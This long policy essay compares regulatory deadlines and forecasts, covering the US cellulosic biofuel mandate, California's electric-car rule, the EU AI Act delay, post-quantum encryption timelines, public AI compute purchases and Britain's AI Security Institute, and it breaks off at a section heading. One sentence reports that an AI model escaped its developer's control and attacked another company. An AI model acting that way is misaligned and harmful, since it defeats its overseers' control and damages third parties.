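Cellulosic biofuel is made from the woody parts of plants, such as switchgrass and crop waste, instead of from food crops. In 2007 Congress ordered American refiners and fuel importers to use growing amounts of it, reaching 16 billion gallons in 2022, although nobody was yet making it on a commercial scale. A 2005 law had required only 250 million gallons from 2013, and the 2007 law moved that requirement up to 2011. Some of those who shaped the 2007 law thought the technology was close to proven, while others doubted the schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2015).

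Congress also included a waiver. Each autumn the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, estimated the next year's supply. If the estimate was below the legal volume, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to lower the requirement to that level by 30 November. The EPA then had to sell waiver credits that refiners could buy instead of the fuel, at a price set by a formula.

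The table gives volumes in millions of gallons, adjusted for energy content. The figures come from the 2015 report, the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2022) and the Alternative Fuels Data Center's *RFS2 Mandates and Net RINs Generated for Cellulosic Biofuels*. Supply is the number of credits producers earned, at one credit per gallon.

| Year | Volume in the 2007 law | EPA's requirement | Supply |
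|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45, struck down in court | 0.02 |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | 33 |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 191 |
| 2018 | 7,000 | 288 | 315 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | 506 |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 669 |

In 2022 the supply of cellulosic biofuel was about 4 percent of the volume set in the law. Without the waiver, refiners would have been required to use billions of gallons more than producers could supply. But the waiver relied on the EPA's forecasts, so refiners still had to pay when a forecast was too high. For 2011 the agency expected 6 million gallons and producers made none. Refiners bought about 4.2 million waiver credits that year at $1.13 each, for a total of roughly $4.8 million. The EPA later proposed to cancel the 2011 requirement.

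### The court asks for a neutral forecast

For 2012, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) projected 6.9 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel, and the EPA projected 8.65 million, or 10.45 million after adjusting for energy content. The EIA assumed that a new commercial plant would run at a quarter of its capacity in its first year, while the EPA relied on the start-up dates that plant owners gave it. The EPA also said it wanted to balance the uncertainty against the aim of "promoting growth in the industry", and feared that a low figure would depress the market.

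The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, sued the agency. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) rejected the forecast because the agency "did not take neutral aim at accuracy". The judges reasoned that Congress had asked for a projection, which means a prediction of what will happen, and that the general purpose of encouraging renewable fuel could not override that specific instruction. They also saw the waiver as protection for refiners, who would otherwise have to buy more fuel than existed or pay fines.

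The ruling still allowed the EPA to depart from the statisticians' estimate and to use producers' own claims if it treated them with suitable caution. The agency could also keep the separate, broader requirement for advanced biofuels at its full level, because other fuels could make up the shortfall.

The judges also distinguished this case from earlier ones in which they had upheld technology-forcing rules, such as a standard for diesel engines. In those cases the government had pressured the companies that could solve the problem. Here the fuel producers owned the plants and had the expertise, but the government pressured their customers, the refiners, who would be fined if the producers failed.

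That criticism applies to Congress's design as well as to the EPA's forecast. Forcing refiners to buy a fuel can help its producers by guaranteeing them a market. But once the forecast has to be neutral, the requirement follows production instead of driving it. A company that builds a plant can expect the EPA to raise the requirement to include its output, which is useful to investors, but no company is required to build one.

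The EPA's forecasts improved. For 2016 to 2019, when it set each requirement just before the year began, its figures were 21 percent too high, 23 percent too high, 9 percent too low and 1 percent too high. Some of the improvement came from having an industry record to study. The EPA set the figures for 2013, 2014 and 2020 after each year had ended, so their near-perfect matches in the table are not evidence of good forecasting.

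### Gas from landfills

Supply rose forty-fold in 2014 because the EPA approved new kinds of cellulosic fuel that July, including compressed and liquefied gas made from rotting waste. Such gas earned more than 97 percent of that year's cellulosic credits, and 99 percent of those for 2022, according to the EIA's *New Renewable Fuel Standard volume targets facilitate renewable natural gas production* (2023). Cellulosic ethanol, the liquid fuel named in the 2005 law, earned 0.7 million credits in 2014 and 1.4 million in 2022 (the later figure is from Biodiesel Magazine's *EPA*, 2023).

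Congress had deliberately widened the definition in 2007, so counting the gas was legal. Yearly supply first passed a billion gallons in 2024, eleven years after the law required it, and nearly all of that supply was gas. Growth now depends on how many vehicles can burn the gas, since by 2022 it made up about 84 percent of the natural gas that American vehicles used.

The law also required the EPA to rewrite the volumes for 2016 onward if it cut a volume by at least half in one year or by 20 percent two years running. The 2010 cut of more than 90 percent met that condition, but the EPA first used the provision in 2022, the last year for which Congress had set volumes.

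Since 2023 the EPA has set the volumes itself, and its first rule covered three years. In 2022 the Congressional Research Service expected that the waiver would no longer matter, but the EPA's own volumes were also too high. The agency cut the 2024 requirement from 1.09 billion to 1.01 billion gallons (EPA, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program*, 2025) and the 2025 requirement from 1.38 billion to 1.21 billion (EPA, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program*, 2026), in each case after the year had ended.

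Gas producers objected to the 2024 waiver. The RNG Coalition's *Petition for Reconsideration* (2025) calls it impermissibly retroactive and argues that the EPA first gave its legal reasoning in the final rule, too late for public comment. A late waiver does hurt companies that expanded in reliance on the requirement, because a shortage would have raised the price of their credits. The EPA answers that under the law it "shall" reduce the volume, and that the law sets no consequence for missing the November date. But the agency refused to waive the requirement for 2023, when supply fell 8 percent short, slightly more than in 2024. That refusal is hard to reconcile with its present view that the waiver is mandatory.

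The EPA set the new volumes more cautiously, requiring 1.36 billion gallons for 2026, less than it had originally set for 2025, and 1.43 billion for 2027 (EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026)).

### California's electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, ordered the largest carmakers to offer vehicles with no emissions, which in practice meant battery cars. These had to make up 2 percent of the cars each company produced for California from 1998 to 2000, 5 percent in 2001 and 2002, and 10 percent from 2003. Unlike the refiners, the carmakers could work on the product themselves, though they needed better batteries from suppliers.

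The board reviewed the program every two years. For the 1996 review, it hired four battery specialists, who reported in December 1995 that advanced batteries would be commercially available by 2000 or 2001. Cars sold in 1998 would therefore have depended mostly on lead-acid batteries, the kind used to start gasoline cars. One critic of the rule said that General Motors' EV1 could go only 60 to 70 miles on a charge and would need about $2,000 in new batteries every two or three years.

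In March 1996 the California Air Resources Board voted unanimously to drop its zero-emission vehicle requirements for 1998 to 2002 and keep the 10 percent requirement for 2003. Its *Final Statement of Reasons for Rulemaking* records more than 4,000 written comments and the board's replies. The board's main fear was that disappointing cars would "poison" the market and set the program back by much more than five years.

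Several commenters asked why the board had not softened the rule instead of repealing the early years. The board itself estimated that 5 percent in 2001 would be about 50,000 cars, so 2 percent would have been about 20,000 and 1 percent about 10,000. The carmakers had told it confidentially that they could build over 14,000 a year from 1998. A 1 percent requirement therefore looked achievable, although the board was right that factory capacity does not guarantee buyers.

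In return, seven carmakers signed agreements to sell cleaner cars nationwide. These cars would make up for the rule's lost emission cuts, which the board had to replace because California had already counted them in its federal plan for reducing smog. The companies also promised to test cars with advanced batteries and to build enough electric cars to meet demand.

The California Air Resources Board also weakened the 10 percent requirement. In November 1998 it let cars with some tailpipe emissions earn partial credit toward the requirement (Salon, Sperling and Friedman, *California's Partial ZEV Credits And LEV II Program*, 1999). In 2001 it halved the remaining electric car requirement for 2003, to 2 percent of sales, apparently conceding that batteries were still too expensive and limited (WardsAuto, *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers*, 2001). The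 specialists, who did not sell cars, had therefore also forecast too early. The board changed the rule again in 2003 after a lawsuit, and in 2008 ordered a redesign for cars from 2015 on.

Sources disagree about how much the rule achieved. The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) found that it had done little to make companies improve the cost or performance of battery cars. The board believed in 1996 that its deadline had already produced significant advances, and *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024), on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, suggests that the rule may have prompted General Motors to build the EV1. The board was judging its own rule, while the institute judged it before battery cars sold in large numbers. Both views could be right if the rule led to early models but carmakers learned from repeated delays that they need not hurry. In September 2024, Legal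 Planet still thought California would need an exponential increase in sales to meet its targets over the next eleven years.

### Europe moves its AI deadline

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, sets its heaviest requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that affect people's access to jobs, education or essential services, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The law did not require companies to invent anything, but lawmakers assumed that technical standards explaining how to comply would be ready, and the standards were late.

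| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The deadline for stand-alone systems slipped 16 months in the two years between the law's adoption and the amendment's approval, a slip rate of about 0.7 months per month.

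In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start of these duties to the arrival of standards and other support, according to Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. That would have worked somewhat like the American fuel waiver, with the timing of the duties depending on readiness. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates let companies plan and prevent delays in writing standards from postponing the duties indefinitely. But if the standards are late again, the EU will need another law to postpone the duties.

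The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the member states followed on 29 June (Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* (2026)). It took effect on 27 July, only six days before the original deadline (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). Until then, companies had to prepare for that deadline even though they expected it to be postponed.

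Supporters argued that it was unreasonable to enforce duties before companies had the means to meet them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that standards are supposed to turn legal requirements into everyday procedures. Danish Standards has an interest in that argument as a standards body, but companies were also concerned about the lack of standards and guidelines for August 2026, according to *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

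Civil society organizations raised objections during the negotiations. Most directly, people whom software screens for jobs or loans must wait another 16 months for the law's protection. The delay also saves money for companies that waited to prepare and does nothing for those that prepared on time. The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin, so a later start lets more systems qualify for it. How much harm the delay does depends on what would have happened if the duties had begun in August 2026. If companies had no agreed way to comply, enforcement then might have produced more paperwork than protection, but the law's broad requirements could still have given regulators grounds to act in the worst cases.

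### Deadlines against an early arrival

Deadlines for replacing encryption guard against quantum computers arriving too soon. Much of the world's communication is protected by mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time but a large enough quantum computer could. An adversary can copy encrypted messages today and read them once such a computer exists.

Mosca's inequality, which takes its name from the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca, is a test of whether an organization is moving fast enough. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years the organization needs to replace its encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the old kind. The organization is too late if

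x + y > z

The last message under the old system goes out y years from now and must stay secret for x years after that. If the machine arrives before that period ends, anyone who kept a copy can read the message.

Suppose an agency has medical records that must stay secret for ten years, it will finish replacing the encryption that protects them at the end of 2030, and a code-breaking machine arrives at the end of 2033. (DARPA is testing whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033, though a useful machine might not be able to break codes.) Counting from the end of 2026, the secrecy period (x) is 10 years, the time needed to replace the encryption (y) is 4, and the time until the machine arrives (z) is 7, so x + y exceeds z by seven years. Any records the agency sends between the end of 2023 and the end of 2030 could become readable while they are still sensitive, and nothing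 the agency does now can protect those sent in the first three years. If the machine does not arrive until the end of 2040, all the records are safe.

For encryption, an organization should plan for the earliest plausible date, even if a later one is more likely. A date that is too early makes agencies spend money sooner than necessary, but one that is too late can expose secrets permanently. The D.C. Circuit was right to want a neutral forecast for fuel, because refiners paid when the EPA's forecast was too high and the waiver existed to protect them.

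The replacement also exists already. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three standards for quantum-resistant encryption in August 2024. Agencies mainly have to find the old encryption methods in their systems and replace them, which is slow but needs no breakthrough.

On 22 June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting deadlines (Kelley, 2026, *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*). Three days later, Kelley (2026) reported in *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* that the White House budget office had told agencies to migrate in phases and submit plans. The table combines dates from *The Complete US Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Regulatory Framework in 2026* (2026) and *NIST and PQC Readiness*, a guide by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

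| Date | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Agencies submit migration plans | – |
| End of 2026 | – | Member states have national plans |
| End of 2030 | Priority federal systems use new methods for exchanging keys; target date for federal contractors to meet NIST's standards | High-risk uses have moved |
| End of 2031 | Priority federal systems use new digital signatures | – |
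| 2035 | Remaining federal systems have moved | Full transition by the end of the year |

The European dates are guidance to member states, while the American ones bind federal agencies. The extra year for signatures makes sense under Mosca's inequality. Forging signatures is useful only while people still trust the old method, so an adversary gains little by copying a signed message today, and x is usually close to zero.

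The American deadline for replacing old encryption has moved earlier. A 2022 presidential memorandum aimed to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035, and the 2026 order moved the deadline for priority systems up by four or five years. Agencies may still miss the new dates, and the White House could then give them more time, as California's board did for carmakers, but an extension would not make the old encryption any safer.

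An agency that cannot move all its systems to post-quantum cryptography in time has to choose which to move first. NIST published guidance on this in October 2026, which *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) described as a way to put the most sensitive systems first. By Mosca's test, the order should also depend on how long the secrets must last. A system whose secrets must last 30 years should usually move before one whose secrets would do equal damage if exposed but expire in a month.

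## Public compute programs: owning machines or buying access

Public compute programs face two timing risks. The machine can arrive later than promised, as large public projects often do, and better machines can arrive sooner than planners expected. An AI supercomputer installed two years late is already dated when people start using it, because manufacturers have released newer hardware since officials chose its parts. Some other public technologies lose less value when they are delayed. Quantum-resistant encryption installed two years late still protects messages sent afterward, and ITER may still be valuable in 2039 because nobody else has built a reactor like it.

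### A good price for the wrong machine

DARPA encountered the second risk in the 1980s. The AI researchers in its Strategic Computing program mostly programmed in LISP and wanted specialized computers that ran it quickly. These LISP machines listed at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and only one person could use each at a time. Ronald Ohlander, who managed many of DARPA's AI projects, set up the Machine Acquisition Program to buy them in bulk through the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) at the University of Southern California.

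According to Good Science Project, ISI placed its first order in March 1984, for 30 machines from Symbolics at $2.8 million, or about $93,000 each. Symbolics was the only manufacturer with a track record, and at first it gave no steep discount. Overall, ISI paid 35 to 45 percent below list price, and it once got $495,000 worth of maintenance for $76,176. It charged DARPA only about 2 percent of what the machines cost. DARPA required every machine to run Common LISP, a standard version of the LISP programming language, so that laboratories could build on each other's programs.

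By the end of 1985 the program had spent over $8 million, but general-purpose workstations could by then run LISP and do other jobs too, and they listed at a third to a quarter of the price. By 1986 almost all the researchers wanted those instead. The program shrank during a budget crisis in 1987 and 1988, and when it recovered, researchers were becoming interested in parallel computers. It spent over $15 million between 1984 and 1992, most of it on machines that were essentially obsolete within a couple of years.

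Good Science Project suggests that DARPA may have trusted the researchers' foresight too much. The researchers chose the machines but lost little by choosing badly, because DARPA paid for them. DARPA's managers knew more about hardware than the researchers did, and some of the managers' projects depended on computers becoming 10 to 100 times more powerful by the end of the decade.

The purchase is easier to defend when researchers' salaries during the wait are counted. With a typical 40 percent discount, DARPA would have paid about $45,000 for a machine listed at $75,000. Two years later, a workstation that could do the work would have listed at $19,000 to $25,000. Waiting would have saved $20,000 to $26,000 per machine, which was probably less than it cost to employ a researcher for those two years. Buying early makes sense when a computer costs less than employing the people who need it.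 The calculation is different for a modern AI supercomputer, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Space on other companies' chip lines

ISI also ran MOSIS, a DARPA service for researchers who designed their own chips. Few universities could afford a chip factory, so MOSIS combined designs from many groups on a single silicon wafer and paid a commercial factory to make it. It opened in January 1981 and returned finished chips in four to ten weeks, according to DARPA's *MOSIS semiconductor service*. In the year to June 1985 it handled 1,706 designs, according to MOSIS 2.0, the service's current operator.

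Because MOSIS owned no factories, it was less exposed to changes in technology. If one manufacturer fell behind, MOSIS could send the next batch to another. It would have to rewrite some software and adjust its design rules, but it did that routinely. The Machine Acquisition Program could also switch suppliers for its next order, but it had already paid in full for the machines it no longer wanted.

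MOSIS also kept operating after it lost its subsidy. DARPA and the NSF paid for students' designs from 1985 until 1996. By then MOSIS had paying customers, so it put student designs into the unused space on their wafers. In USC Viterbi's *MOSIS Free-Chips-for-Students Program Nears Quarter Century Mark* (2005), Piña of MOSIS compares this to a bus line: "The student work goes in the empty seats." The main expense was one or two weeks of staff time per batch. All About Circuits reports that MOSIS is still operating and has since added the manufacturer GlobalFoundries as a supplier.

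A compute program can copy the brokerage more easily than the free wafer space. Filling spare space on a wafer costs almost nothing. Filling spare hours on an AI computer would also cost almost nothing, but AI computers have few spare hours when demand is high.

### What a two-year delay costs

Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every N months. If a machine arrives D months after officials fixed its parts and price, the share of its relative value that has gone is

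1 − 2^(−D/N)

Relative value means the machine's computing power compared with what the same money would buy on the day it arrives. For a two-year delay, D is 24.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the performance of AI hardware per dollar was improving by about 30 percent a year, which halves the price of a given level of performance about every 32 months. The LISP machines lost value much faster. If a workstation did the same work for a third to a quarter of the price after two years, the price halved every 12 to 15 months.

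| Doubling time (N) | Based on | Relative value lost in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 32 months | AI hardware, 2024 estimate | 41% |
| 24 months | Illustration | 50% |
| 15 months | Workstations at a third of the price | 67% |
| 12 months | Workstations at a quarter of the price | 75% |

If computing prices kept falling at the 2024 rate, a $500 million machine that arrived two years late would have the computing power of a new one costing about $296 million. The estimate leaves out buildings, networks and electricity, and the rate can change quickly. A chip shortage can stop prices from falling, while a new kind of chip can make an older one unattractive very quickly, as workstations did to LISP machines.

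The formula applies only to delays after the order. If officials take two extra years to decide but then buy the latest chips, they lose two years of research but not 41 percent of the machine. A contract can also let the supplier substitute newer chips before delivery. The loss matters more to some users than others. A weather model that needs a fixed number of calculations runs just as well on an aging machine, but researchers who want to study the largest AI models may no longer be able to run them on it.

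### What governments are buying now

| Program | Public money | Capacity | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | $2.6 billion over six years proposed in 2023 | Contributed computing time and credits | Pilot since January 2024 |
| US Genesis Mission | $293 million in research awards, March 2026 | Shared with the Energy Department's laboratories | Under way |
| UK AI Research Resource | Over £1 billion for expansion | From 21 to 420 AI exaflops | 2030 |
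| UK supercomputer, Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | 24 megawatts available to the machine | First quarter of 2028 |
| UK mixed-chip AI supercomputer | £750 million | Not published | 2030 |
| EU AI factories | Varies by site | 19 sites | Opening in stages |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, of which €1 billion from the EU is firm | At least 75,000 or 100,000 processors each | Mid-2028 |

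One AI exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second, at the low precision that AI programs can tolerate.

The National AI Research Resource would give American university researchers and small companies computing power they cannot afford. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, including $750 million for new resources every two years to keep the equipment current. In January 2024 the NSF started with a smaller pilot that relied largely on computing time and credits from other agencies and companies.

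The White House has since put more weight on the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up science with AI that it announced in November 2025. The Energy Department runs it and owns some of the world's largest supercomputers. In October 2025, the department announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips for its Argonne laboratory near Chicago. But *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, was still warning in April 2026 about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing.

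The Genesis Mission had no defined budget when it began. The $293 million pays for research projects, which can receive $6 million to $15 million each in their second phase. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, but it will take the money from the NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The administration also asked Congress to cut the budget of the NSF, which runs the National AI Research Resource, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion for fiscal 2027. Congress has often rejected such requests, but a program that depends on other people's spare capacity can do little to plan around the uncertainty.

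Britain's largest current project is a supercomputer in Edinburgh. In August 2024 a newly elected government withdrew the £800 million its predecessor had promised for it, along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a group of computers for AI work. In June 2025 ministers revived the project with £750 million. Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge* treated this as a renewed commitment to the old plan. Officials opened the competition to supply the machine only in July 2026, almost two years after the cancellation.

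In July 2025 the government planned to switch the machine on in 2027, according to the science department's policy paper *UK Compute Roadmap* (DSIT, 2025). By autumn 2026 EPCC, the university center that will run it, expected to announce a supplier in early 2027 and start the service in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC newsletter, 2026). If the original date meant the middle of 2027, the start had slipped by about eight months in 15, or roughly half a month for every month that passed. The building is on schedule, and EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) reports that its frame was completed in September.

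The delay before the order has not made the machine obsolete, because nobody has chosen its chips yet. EPCC's director, Mark Parsons, was disappointed by the slow pace but said scientists had used the time to adapt many common programs to this kind of machine. The more serious harm is a gap in service, because EPCC shut down the existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2, in November 2026, more than 12 months before its replacement. Parsons blamed the government's research funding body, UKRI, and called its decision inexplicable. He has a stake because he runs the center that lost the machine, but nobody disputes the gap.

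DSIT plans to increase the capacity of the AI Research Resource, a separate program, twentyfold between 2025 and 2030, using a mix of government supercomputers and cloud services. Capacity would have to double about every 14 months, much faster than hardware improves, so most of the growth has to come from spending more. The program would still fall far behind the largest companies. DSIT also forecasts that the most advanced AI will need 10,000 times as much computing by the end of the decade. If both figures are right, the program's capacity will shrink by a factor of 500 relative to what the most advanced AI requires. The program would still be useful, since most academic research does not involve training the largest models.

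In June 2026 the UK government announced a second £750 million machine, separate from the one in Edinburgh. *A decisive shift to power British AI* (2026) describes it as a mixture of chips for different tasks, due in 2030, with £400 million of the budget set aside for specialized chips. Officials planned to commit £150 million of that in summer 2026 and the other £250 million later, as the most promising designs matured.

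The European Union is trying both owning machines and buying access. EuroHPC, a body through which the EU and member countries buy supercomputers, supports 19 AI factories, which offer computing and technical help to researchers and small companies. It owns the machines it buys for them, and in early 2026 it sought a supplier for one in Vienna (EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software* (2026)). Private consortia will build and run up to seven much larger gigafactories, where EuroHPC will only buy computing time, as an "anchor customer" (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)).

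The gigafactories are already late. The EU opened the competition only after several postponements, according to Sedlák's *EU chce konečně stavět obří AI datacentra*, a report for a Czech technology site. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the date for operation. EuroHPC then extended the bid deadline from 12 November 2026 to 3 December for the three larger sites and to 4 February 2027 for the four smaller ones. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the longer extension to member states needing time to finish their budgets. Nobody has ordered chips yet, so the delay, as in Edinburgh, postpones access to computing power but doesn't leave purchased hardware losing value.

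### Owning, leasing, credits and stages

A government can buy a machine outright or lease part of one for a fixed term. It can give researchers cloud credits to spend with a commercial provider as needed. It can also buy in stages and choose each batch of chips later.

| | Cost | Control | Security | If political support fades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owning | Low per hour if the machine is busy; government bears the aging | Government decides who uses it and for what | Government can isolate the machine | Easy to cancel before the order, hard afterward |
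| Leasing | Includes the owner's profit; can pass the aging to the owner | Limited to the contract | Depends on the owner | Safe until the contract ends |
| Cloud credits | High per hour, unless donated | Provider sets the terms | Work runs on the provider's systems | Can stop quickly |
| Staged purchase | Later money buys better chips | Same as owning | Same as owning | Later stages are easy to cut |

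Owning is usually cheaper than renting when demand is steady. Suppose a machine costs $50 million to buy and $10 million a year to run, and lasts five years, for a total of $100 million. If renting the same capacity around the clock costs $40 million a year, or $200 million over five years, owning is cheaper as long as researchers would use the machine more than half the time. But if rental prices fall at the rate hardware costs did in 2024, five years of rent comes to about $127 million, and owning is cheaper only if the machine is busy more than about 79 percent of the time. Britain could probably keep a machine that busy, because DSIT reported in 2025 that its public systems were routinely oversubscribed.

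Security is an even stronger reason to own machines. A government can keep classified work or dangerous biological data on a machine it fully controls. It can also reserve computing time for its own priorities, as DSIT has for Britain's AI Security Institute.

A lease works best when officials don't know how fast hardware will improve. The gigafactory operators must raise the money to build the sites, and the public pays for computing time only once the sites are running. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an analysis by a digital policy group, reports that the EU's commitment to each site cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of its computing equipment and that member states must at least match it. Operators must find other customers for the rest, which gives them a reason to keep the equipment current. A lease protects the public less if the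 contract fixes an hourly price in 2027, because the EU could still be paying that price years later, when the same work costs much less elsewhere.

Open Future's main objection is that the other customers might be global cloud companies, which may be the only ones large enough to fill the sites. The EU's rules allow these companies to operate their share outside some of the sovereignty conditions. The EU could end up helping to finance capacity for the foreign companies it wants to depend on less. Bidders who start with a few large customers must present a plan to find more, but the plan depends on European demand that does not exist yet.

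Cloud credits are the fastest option because the machines already exist. They suit a researcher who needs a lot of computing for two weeks, or a program that is still learning what its users want. They also let users change equipment at will, much as MOSIS could change factories. No market for such credits existed in 1984, but if DARPA could have given them to its researchers, they could have moved to workstations without abandoning any equipment.

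Donated credits cost the government nothing, but they give the donor influence. In October 2026 Britain announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). On paper, the companies are contributing up to twice as much as the government, but they presumably value the credits at their own prices, which may be well above what the computing costs them. If the lab builds its work around their models, it may also find it hard to switch when the credits run out.

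Buying in stages reduces the risk of buying the wrong hardware. Suppose a program has $100 million, and $1 million buys one unit of computing today. Spending everything now gives 100 units. Spending half now and half in two years, at the 2024 rate of improvement, gives 50 units now and about 85 more then. Over the first five years both plans do almost the same amount of work, about 500 unit-years, because the staged program has only half as many machines for the first two years. At the rate at which LISP machines lost value, however, the staged plan would do 40 to 70 percent more work. Staging therefore adds little when hardware improves steadily, but it protects well against a sudden change.

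Britain's order for new chips has a further safeguard because it is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets an agreed specification. DSIT wants chips for inference (running trained AI models), and its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) argues that the market is moving toward such specialized designs. Researchers made a similar argument for LISP machines in 1983, but the British government will pay only for chips that outperform the best current ones. Chips that meet the test in 2026 would still lose about 65 percent of their relative value, at the 2024 rate, if they had to wait for the full machine in 2030. Installing them in an existing part of the AI Research Resource would avoid most of that loss.

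Governments can abandon the later stages of a compute program, as they can with the fusion milestone program. The EU plans to contribute €100 million to each smaller gigafactory and €200 million to each larger one in the first phase, then four times as much in the second, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). If it supports all seven sites, the first phase will cost €1 billion and the second €4 billion. Only the first-phase money is firm, because the rest depends on an EU budget that starts in 2028. An operator that buys land and power for the full site before then risks not receiving the second-phase money.

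Neither owning machines nor buying access protects a program from cancellation before contracts are signed. The UK government canceled Edinburgh's planned supercomputer at that stage in 2024. The computer room and 30-megawatt power supply that EPCC had built by the end of 2020 remained, which made Edinburgh an obvious site when ministers changed their minds. Buildings and grid connections also age far more slowly than chips, so a government that expects its plans to change can reasonably build them first and order the processors as late as possible.

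Oversight rules do not yet reflect this difference. The Senate Appropriations Committee, worried about late and overpriced projects, wants agencies to report any cost overrun above 10 percent immediately, according to its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It also asks GAO to report twice a year on delays to the NSF's major construction projects. An agency would have to tell the committee immediately if it paid 11 percent too much for a computer, but not if it accepted one two years late at the agreed price, even though at the 2024 rate the government would have lost 41 percent of what it paid for.

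## AI safety institutes: legal basis, budget and mission

Britain's science department, which is paying for much of the country's public AI computing, also runs the AI Security Institute and reserves computing time for it. A body that tests AI systems owns little hardware that can go out of date, but it depends on its staff and on access to unreleased models, and it can lose both quickly. It also has to be ready before the systems it tests arrive, so it can be hurt more if they come early than if they come late.

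### AI that arrives ahead of schedule

Some famous AI predictions came true late, including Simon and Newell's prediction of a computer chess champion, which was off by almost 30 years. In recent years, though, AI capabilities have often arrived on time or early. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of high school competition problems. They expected the best system to solve about 13 percent of the problems by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting* that a system had reached 50 percent by June 2022, about three years early.

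Officials who test AI have seen the same rapid progress. The encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute* quotes the institute's December 2025 finding that AI systems beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts do laboratory work that had been beyond them. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed it had lost control of one of its models, which then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. AI safety institutes therefore have to withstand other forecasting errors besides technology arriving late.

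### Britain's institute

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Its official mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, so its founders, unlike those of most technology programs, were considering that the technology might arrive early. The government promised to keep the institute's funding at the 2024–25 level every year until 2030, if the institute could show that it still needed the money and later spending reviews agreed. The budget has been about £66 million a year.

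In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. He did not need Parliament's approval, because no law defines the institute. It is a research organization inside the science department that tests leading systems before companies release them, and it has given out more than £15 million in grants. It has over 100 technical staff and says it has "priority access to top models".

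That access depends on the companies' consent. Before the 2024 election, Kyle said that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share information about their tests, and Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models (Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). Ministers became less definite in office. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, and the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Baroness Lloyd made the same point in the House of Lords that October when a peer asked about binding regulatory functions (Parallel Parliament).

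The UK government's legislative program of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). It did include a bill that would let companies test innovative AI products under temporarily relaxed rules (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*).

### The American center

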